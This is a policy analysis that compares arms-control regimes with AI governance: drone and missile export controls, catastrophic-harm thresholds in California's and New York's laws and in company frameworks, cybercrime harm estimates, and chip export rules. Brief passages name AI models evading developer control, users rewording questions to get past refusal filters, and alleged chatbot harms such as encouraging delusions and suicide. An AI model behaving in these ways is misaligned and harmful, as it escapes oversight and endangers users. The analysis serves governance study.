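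Armed groups were using small drones before either army in Ukraine depended on them. In October 2016 Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq shot down an Islamic State drone the size of a model aeroplane and took it back to their outpost. It exploded as they dismantled it and killed two of them. Within months Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters in Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, said in 2017 that the group had flown 70 drones in one 24-hour period and that the Iraqi advance had nearly stopped.

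Export controls aimed at governments would have done little about this, because the group could buy hobby drones through ordinary shops and middlemen. The manufacturer had more influence. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, programmed its drones not to fly over much of Iraq and Syria, although a capable user could remove the restriction. China has banned the export of any civilian drone for military use since 2023, but Chinese parts still reach both armies in Ukraine.

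The United States has meanwhile loosened its own rules. In August 2026 it raised the endurance at which national security controls on certain drones begin from 30 minutes to three hours (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Exporters no longer need a licence to send drones below the new limit to most destinations if the drones' range is under 300 km. Steptoe, a law firm, notes that stricter controls remain on drones with sensitive cameras or navigation equipment, so that buyers cannot obtain this equipment by removing it from a cheap drone. Exporters also still need a licence for certain military buyers. The bureau has reason to think that foreign customers could get similar drones elsewhere, which makes a unilateral ban costly and not very effective. But the change also removes a record of who bought what, which might have helped investigators after an attack.

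### Agreements on ordinary weapons

Three international agreements cover much of what the MTCR leaves out, but all are weaker. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members keep common lists, and the old American 30-minute threshold for drones matched an entry on those lists. Members tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but each government decides for itself what to export. Changing the lists requires the consent of every member, including Russia, so agreeing on tighter rules for battlefield drones would be difficult.

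The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is binding, and more than 110 states have joined. It covers eight classes of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, but not unarmed hobby drones. A member must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must assess the risk of serious abuses, and refuse if that risk is "overriding". Exporting governments make these judgments themselves, and the treaty has no inspectors. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia never signed.

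In the UN Programme of Action on small arms, a political commitment adopted in 2001, governments promise to mark guns for tracing, keep records, guard their stockpiles and destroy surplus weapons. Many governments wanted it to restrict civilian ownership and ban sales to non-state groups, but the United States objected and the final text did neither. Each country therefore still sets its own rules on who may own a gun.

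### Annan's complaint about guns

In 2000, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote that small arms killed so many people that they could well be called weapons of mass destruction. He wrote that in most years their death toll greatly exceeded that of the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet no global regime limited their spread as others did for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

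The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that there were 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, and that killers used guns in 47 per cent of the cases where the method is known. If the rest followed the same pattern:

458,000 × 0.47 ≈ 215,000 gun homicides

The two atomic bombs had killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people, approximately, by the end of 1945. Gun homicides alone still match the highest estimate, without counting suicides or deaths in war. Whether Annan's "greatly" is accurate depends on the estimate used, but his comparison holds up well.

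The MTCR's guidelines give its purpose as limiting the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so its defenders can fairly reply that it was not designed to reduce total deaths. If it prevents one nuclear strike, it has served its purpose even if gun deaths never fall. But this defence does not explain why guns had no comparable regime, which was Annan's question.

Missiles are more tightly controlled than small arms partly for practical reasons. Where the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) works, it does so because few countries can make a large rocket engine or an accurate guidance system. Many workshops can make a gun, and it lasts for decades. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that the world had about a billion firearms, 85 per cent of them in civilian hands. Export controls can still keep new rifles and ammunition from an army that is committing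 atrocities, but they would not reach most of the guns used in ordinary murders. The difference is also partly political, because governments that readily deny missiles to other states have been much less willing to accept international rules on their own citizens' guns.

### Programmes the regime slowed

Spector credits diplomacy based on the MTCR's standards with several successes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile project in 1990. Brazil stopped two missile programmes in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up its ballistic missile and the related space launcher in 1994. Several eastern European states scrapped their Category I missiles, and Libya agreed in 2003 to scrap its own.

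He also says that outside events, such as changes of government, the Soviet collapse and the Gulf War, helped in virtually every case. This makes it hard to know how many programmes would have ended anyway. The most convincing claim for the regime is that it made parts slower and more expensive to get, and gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when a government was ready to stop. South Africa, for instance, had to end its launcher programme to win American support for joining the regime.

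Missile controls have a much worse record against determined governments. Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all expanded their missile forces while outside the MTCR, as India did before it joined. South Korea's geography was the basis for the MTCR's minimum range. The United States limited South Korean missiles to a range of 180 km in 1979, later raised the limit to 300 km and then 800 km, and dropped it in 2021.

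CSIS points out that Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now supply missiles to Russia. Iran has also armed a non-state group, the Houthi rebels in Yemen. In December 2017 the US ambassador to the UN displayed the remains of an Iranian-made ballistic missile that the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia. Under the MTCR's guidelines, exporters should consider the risk that a missile will reach terrorists, but Iran never agreed to follow the guidelines.

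## AI models: catastrophic-harm thresholds in law and company policy

California's and New York's AI laws both define the harm they address by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage, which a developer can only forecast. The laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, reprints the definition in its safety framework. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

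- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the definition excludes harm from information that was already public, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity by the federal government. The public source must be something other than a large AI model, so a developer cannot claim the first exclusion because a competitor's chatbot gives the same information.

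SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. The law does not ban models that pose such risks, so the threshold mainly determines which dangers the framework has to cover.

### Fifty people or a hundred

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act also began with a figure of 100 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely tracks California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes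 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the same threshold for both states.

xAI's figure moved too. In August 2025 the company focused on events that would cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (xAI, 2025), and by December it had adopted California's definition.

These changes matter less than they seem to, because no developer can forecast casualties well enough to tell a risk of 60 deaths from a risk of 110. The requirement of a single incident and the limits on which model actions count exclude far more cases.

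The European Union sets no numerical threshold for harm. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage "systemic risks", which are large-scale threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers can follow a 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists four such risks, and developers who follow it must also look for others. xAI (2026) built its June 2026 framework around the same four risks and describes them without a casualty figure.

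Some companies set their own thresholds much higher than the law does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and does not adopt any statutory definition. Both companies address the legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI does so in its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

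| | People | Damage | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or loss of control |
| **New York's RAISE Act (final)** | As in California | As in California | Closely follows California |
| **EU code of practice** | No figure | No figure | Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
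| **xAI, August 2025** | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves itself |

### What the definitions leave to other law

Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each use a chatbot to write letters and steal $100,000. They take $1 billion in total, but SB 53's definition does not cover these losses, because they come from 10,000 separate incidents, each directed by a person. The fraudsters can still be prosecuted under fraud law if the police find them.

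The definition also does not cover sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish them without consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make sharing them a crime.

A chatbot that gives one user dangerous advice falls under consumer protection and product liability law. A separate California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most state AI laws cover everyday matters such as bias and discrimination, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, so laws on catastrophic harm are the exception.

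The EU code covers somewhat less severe harms than SB 53. It includes harmful manipulation, a category SB 53 lacks, and developers that follow the code must report serious incidents, which can include a single death. SB 53 also has a lower threshold for some reports. A developer must tell the state if the theft of a model or a loss of control over it injures even one person. But a person using a model to help injure ten others does not by itself trigger a report.

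### Novices, experts and states

A company cannot test how many deaths a model would cause, so most developers set thresholds by capability. They usually measure uplift, which is how much a tool adds to an actor's ability to cause harm, compared with what was already available. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because if each model were compared only with the one before it, the danger could grow steadily without any model crossing the threshold.

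| | Less skilled attackers | Experts and well-funded teams | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, July 2026** | Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon for people with, say, a science degree | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon | No threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | "High": meaningful help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided |
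| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The three companies agree most closely on the threshold for models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability without definitive evidence that it had crossed this threshold, and Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

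Anthropic describes the more capable attacker as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, trying to cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Without AI, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and a failed biological weapons programme, comes close to this description.

Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. Under the earlier wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" such a team, and the company had admitted in April that, taken literally, many models already did. The new test is clearer but harder to meet, because a model could save a team years of work without replacing the specialist the team needs.

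The biological thresholds hardly address states. Anterola and colleagues write that even OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for experts do not cover state weapons programmes, and Google DeepMind has no threshold for experts. Leaving states out is reasonable if the concern is uplift, since a government can hire its own specialists.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research does cover threats from governments. Once AI doubles the pace of AI progress, the policy recommends that developers show that nobody, including teams "backed by top-tier states", could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the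 threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

The cyber thresholds do not specify a type of attacker. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do with little human help, so the attacker could be anyone with access. The company first placed a model at that level on 1 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, OpenAI's Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

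These policies change quickly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, and that the new monitoring for its models added about 20 per cent to computing costs. On 2 December Anthropic still listed its July version as current.

#### Old lists in new filters

Once a company has decided whom to worry about, it still has to decide which questions a model should refuse. In December 2025 xAI borrowed part of the answer from older regimes. Its filters were meant to block help with obtaining any pathogen on the US select agent list or the Australia Group's list, or any Schedule 1 chemical. The company would release a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times at a 5 per cent rate would still have a good chance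 of an answer:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks a question once will probably block it again. But a determined user would reword the question.

For nuclear and radiological weapons, xAI relied on controls run by others, arguing that strict controls on nuclear material would prevent anyone from acting on its models' output. This is a good argument about nuclear bombs, but it is weaker for dirty bombs, given that GAO's investigators bought radioactive material with forged licences.

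### Which thieves the developers plan for

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so anyone setting a threshold for misuse must also make an assumption about thieves.

RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels for AI model weights in 2024. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the world's leading cyber powers, and level 5 should stop their highest-priority operations.

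For models that could help novices make weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that reach the thresholds for novel weapons or automated research, it recommends security roughly in line with level 4. At the automated research threshold, it also recommends that developers be able to stop malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

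These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its rivals do not. Its own plan for the research threshold includes ambitious projects to develop defences against the best-resourced attackers, but the company has not promised to have them ready when the threshold is reached. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. That may be true, but foreign intelligence services will not delay their attacks until the industry agrees.

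Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended RAND security level 2 for models that cross its biological or cyber thresholds, and higher levels for those that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework lists security measures, such as access management and layered defences, but does not promise to meet a RAND level. xAI said in 2025 that its security could stop "a motivated non-state actor", and its 2026 goal is to stop insiders and state-sponsored attackers as well.

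The lower security levels make sense if the danger is that a model will teach novices, because a government that steals the model is unlikely to share it with them. But the theft would include all of the model's capabilities, so weights that a company guards at level 2 because of the biological knowledge they contain may also be useful to the government for cyber attacks or AI research.

### Cyber attacks in the expected-harm formula

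Capability thresholds are hard to compare with harm thresholds. Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' cyber thresholds on a common scale by estimating the expected harm from each type of attack (number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success). They divided attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled individuals who attack in bulk to operators with the resources of a state.

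Their starting point is an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the whole world, with spending on security. Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords:

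80 million attempts × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion a year

They then asked what would happen if the public could freely use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assumed that the model would add 20 per cent more phishing attempts and that 12 per cent of these would succeed:

16 million attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

Adding up the figures in the study's appendix for all ten types of attack gives these totals by tier:

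| Tier | Typical attacks | Harm without AI | Harm added by AI | Share of added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 39% |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 34% |
| 3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 27% |
| 4 | Unknown flaws in well-defended systems, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion | Under 1% |
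| 5 | Disruption of infrastructure, attacks on a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | Under 0.1% |
| **Total** | | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** | |

Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from the two least skilled tiers of attackers. The top two tiers, which include the state-level attackers that high-end controls usually target, contribute less than half a per cent, partly because the study assumes that AI helps them very little.

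To find how tightly a company would have to restrict such a model, the study divides SB 53's $1 billion by the total:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5 per cent

To meet the threshold, a developer would have to cut the model's effective exposure to attackers to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would allow. In the study's estimates, ordinary safety filters would still leave $39.3 billion of added harm, far above the threshold. Limiting access to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion, which is below it. An estimated half of that remaining harm would come from tier 3, because vetting keeps out amateurs much better than it keeps out a criminal group with a front company.

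#### How much weight the result can bear

The authors chose nearly all the inputs themselves. They set the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they call the dominance of the lower tiers a modelling choice, not a finding. They also made their own estimates of the effects of filters and vetting. The 1.5 per cent figure depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime as well. It would be about 7 per cent if that cost were $100 billion a year and 0.7 per cent if it were $1 trillion.

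The comparison with SB 53 is loose because the $67.9 billion is a year's total across millions of attacks, whereas SB 53 counts damage from a single incident. The paper acknowledges this and uses the $1 billion only as a reference point. A model could cause more than $1 billion in damage every year through phishing alone without any single incident meeting SB 53's threshold.

The total excludes AI's help to defenders, which is probably greatest against phishing and common malware. If defenders cut the added harm in the bottom two tiers by three-quarters, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The total also includes only extra attacks, not any rise in the success rate of existing ones. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 per cent, that would add $16 billion.

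The study's conclusion about public access still holds, since even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion. The study proposes extra safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. By the study's own figures, a model that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm. The proposed trigger therefore detects the skill needed for tier 3 attacks, while most of the estimated harm comes from attackers who do not need that skill. The dollar figures give little support for this trigger, although the study says the trigger does not depend on them.

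They did not produce a similar figure for biology. Attacks are too rare to provide a baseline, and existing tests mostly measure planning and knowledge, not the harder work of preparing and spreading a biological agent.

### Small harms and general law

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) recommended that a federal law use a definition in line with California's. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the company's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, independent evaluators would report catastrophic risks to the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge to block a model's release. TechSpot complained that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently fall below the bill's thresholds.

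A serious objection to the draft's catastrophe threshold is that no other federal agency could suspend a model, so the threshold would also limit what the government could do about lesser harms. Small incidents can also give warning of large ones. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs. It treats this as a reason to worry less about misuse, since a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. That works only if someone is looking for the small cases and acts on them. Aum's neighbours complained about the smell two years before the Tokyo attack, but their complaints did not prevent it.

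Defenders of a high threshold reply that general law already covers the smaller harms. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not the criminal used AI, and people injured by a product can sue its maker. Anthropic similarly points out that it has a separate usage policy for harms that its catastrophe policy leaves out.

Cybercrime is a hard test for this reply. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. That is about $19,300 per complaint, so it would take about 52,000 average cases to reach $1 billion. Nearly all of these acts were already illegal, and the estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide suggests that the law does little to deter them. Many of the criminals live abroad, and few police forces will pursue a suspect in another country over a $19,300 loss.

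This does not mean that lawmakers should lower the threshold for AI models. Someone who wants a phishing email asks for a polite message from a bank, as a bank employee would. According to the study's figures, filters leave 60 per cent of the harm from the lowest tier, and the vetting that would remove nearly all of it would also shut out most ordinary users. Email filters and banks' payment checks are probably a better defence against such fraud than rules about models. Vetting makes more sense for the few capabilities that most customers never need.

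General law looks stronger in the lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen suits over similar harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

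None of these harms involved close to 50 people in a single incident, and the states did not need a law on catastrophic AI risk to bring their cases. But the states sued only after people had been hurt, and a settlement may take years. The suits are also possible because the states know whom to sue. Someone who loses $19,300 to a phishing email usually cannot identify the sender, let alone the model that wrote it.

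## AI chips and training compute: controls on the largest developers

California's SB 53 covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, so a model could meet every part of the state's definition of catastrophic risk and still fall outside the law. The European Union uses 10²⁵. These numbers are called compute thresholds, where "compute" means computing power. Developers can count operations from their own records, but they have to guess how many people a model might kill.

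The US government also controls compute at an earlier stage, by deciding which foreign companies may buy or rent the chips. Both kinds of rule are based on the assumption that dangerous AI requires so much computing power that only a large company or a state could build it.

### Why chips look like a chokepoint

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but a factory has to make each chip and someone has to deliver it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, base their case for controlling chips on this difference and on four properties of compute:

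- It is detectable. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and a developer can report operations.
- Few firms produce it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan prints most of them.

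The paper discusses measures such as an international chip registry and reports from cloud companies on large training runs, though its 19 authors disagree about which are desirable. It advises governments to exclude small-scale computing from controls and to use compute controls only for dangers that justify acting in advance. The main weaknesses it identifies are that better algorithms could reduce the compute a developer needs, some specialised models may be dangerous with very little compute, and controls give people a reason to smuggle.

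### Counting operations

For a standard language model, engineers estimate training compute from the number of weights, also called parameters, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from):

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

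The thresholds are easier to picture as numbers of chips. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s needed for a 90-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | President Biden's 2023 executive order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked in 2025) | 32 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 3,200 |
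| 10²⁶ | California and New York | 32,000 |

At $30,000 each, 32,000 chips cost almost $1 billion, so few companies could cross the American threshold. California narrows the group further by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU rule is more flexible because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk but lets the developer try to rebut this, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

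### American export rules in late 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese armed forces. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips, to fall just outside the limits. The Iskander-E missile similarly falls just outside the limits on missile exports. A year later, the US government extended the chip limits to cover the A800 and H800.

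The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended chip licensing worldwide. An exemption for small buyers would have let limited amounts of compute go anywhere except arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each buyer's annual limit was equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. The framework would also have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

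The present rules took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced them and formally rescinded the 2025 framework. Because the worldwide requirement is gone, buyers in most allied countries no longer need a small-buyer exemption.

| Customer | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, buying chips | Needs a licence |
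| The same company, renting chips in a data centre abroad | The data centre's supplier or operator needs a licence above a set amount of compute, except for commercial recommender systems |
| Buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needs a licence, unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter files reports |
| Buyer in Britain or Japan, with no parent in an embargoed country | Usually needs no licence |

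The US has loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200. The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to American customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that nobody on a prohibited list can use the chips remotely.

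Renting had been the larger gap in the controls. The bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that they could not buy.

The new rule sets the limit for renting at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800:

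12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the same 40 per cent efficiency, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek-R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A customer just under the licensing limit could repeat that training run in about four months.

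The bureau says it is concerned that embargoed countries will use advanced AI for military and intelligence work, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule therefore targets companies by where they are headquartered, whatever their size, but exempts those that buy only small volumes. It also exempts recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, because they do not pose the same threat.

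The controls are difficult to enforce. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that is 100,000 chips, with which a single company could reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Even so, the controls may have contributed to a large imbalance. About 72 per cent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

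### Rivals, rogue actors and non-members

Proposals for stronger controls differ over whom they should stop. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes one approach for states and another for terrorists. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will deter one another from building AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. A government that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

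Threats against data centres do not deter terrorist groups, which don't have any, so the strategy for "rogue actors" is denial. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect the weights of powerful models from theft, and have developers build in safeguards against misuse.

Deterrence between states works only if each can see what the other is doing. Satellite images can reveal a data centre with 100,000 chips but not a better algorithm. If much of AI's progress comes from algorithms, a government could easily misjudge how far its rival has got, and that mistake might lead to an air strike.

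Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a cooperative approach. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI developers and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also use export controls on chips and models to stop non-members from undercutting them. This is close to the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the pressure falling on governments that refuse to join.

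The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in 2025. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s. Universities and small companies own clusters of that size, so the treaty's controls would extend beyond the largest developers.

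Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow technology that depends on scarce materials, while AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity, that private companies are spreading through the whole economy. A regime that tried to keep AI from most countries would deny them its medical and educational uses along with its military ones, and inspectors would struggle to separate civilian from military use.

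Supporters of chip controls can reply that they would restrict only the largest clusters, rather than treat all AI like plutonium. A hospital could still use AI to read scans. The NPT similarly lets countries run nuclear power stations under inspection, although uranium enrichment is also dual-use.

That is a fair answer about who would bear the burden, but AI still differs from nuclear material in two ways. First, anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them endlessly, whereas a bomb's worth of plutonium makes only one bomb. Second, a bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, though specialists dispute the figure, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for training compute. If better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about two years, and an agreement with a fixed threshold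 would no longer cover it.

### Fraud and disinformation on consumer hardware

Edward Kembery made a similar prediction about algorithms in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024). He argued that most AI governance relied on a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which capable models need large, visible infrastructure. He expected smaller, decentralised open models to weaken the link between capability and infrastructure. He suggested controlling access to models, overseeing scattered compute and improving information security, but accepted that these measures would also have limits.

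Prateek Puri of RAND, in *Small models, big threats* (2026), collected test results for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge, then looked at how large a model had to be to reach a given average. For an average of 35 per cent, the necessary size fell roughly tenfold in a year. That year probably ended around May 2025, the date of the web pages he cites.

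The result is about model size, which affects the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it. Developers often make a small model good by training it for longer, so training compute may not have fallen tenfold. The best score on the leaderboard was also only 52 per cent, and Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on such tests without making them more useful.

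He then asked how much hardware a criminal would need. He took real cases, including a network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars, and broke each into steps such as writing a post, cloning a voice or generating an image. He ran small models on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017, to measure how much computing each step used, then added up the results. To allow for uncertainty, he repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, image resolutions and message lengths.

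Nearly all the simulated campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware, such as a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s would have been enough for even the highest estimates, and they were available on eBay for a few thousand dollars. None of this hardware was under export control.

Puri did not launch any campaigns, so the simulation shows only that a criminal could produce the material. He cites other research on whether it would fool anyone. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people identified fake faces and voices only about 60 per cent of the time. The Brexit accounts are weaker evidence, because the number of posts is a poor measure of how many votes they changed.

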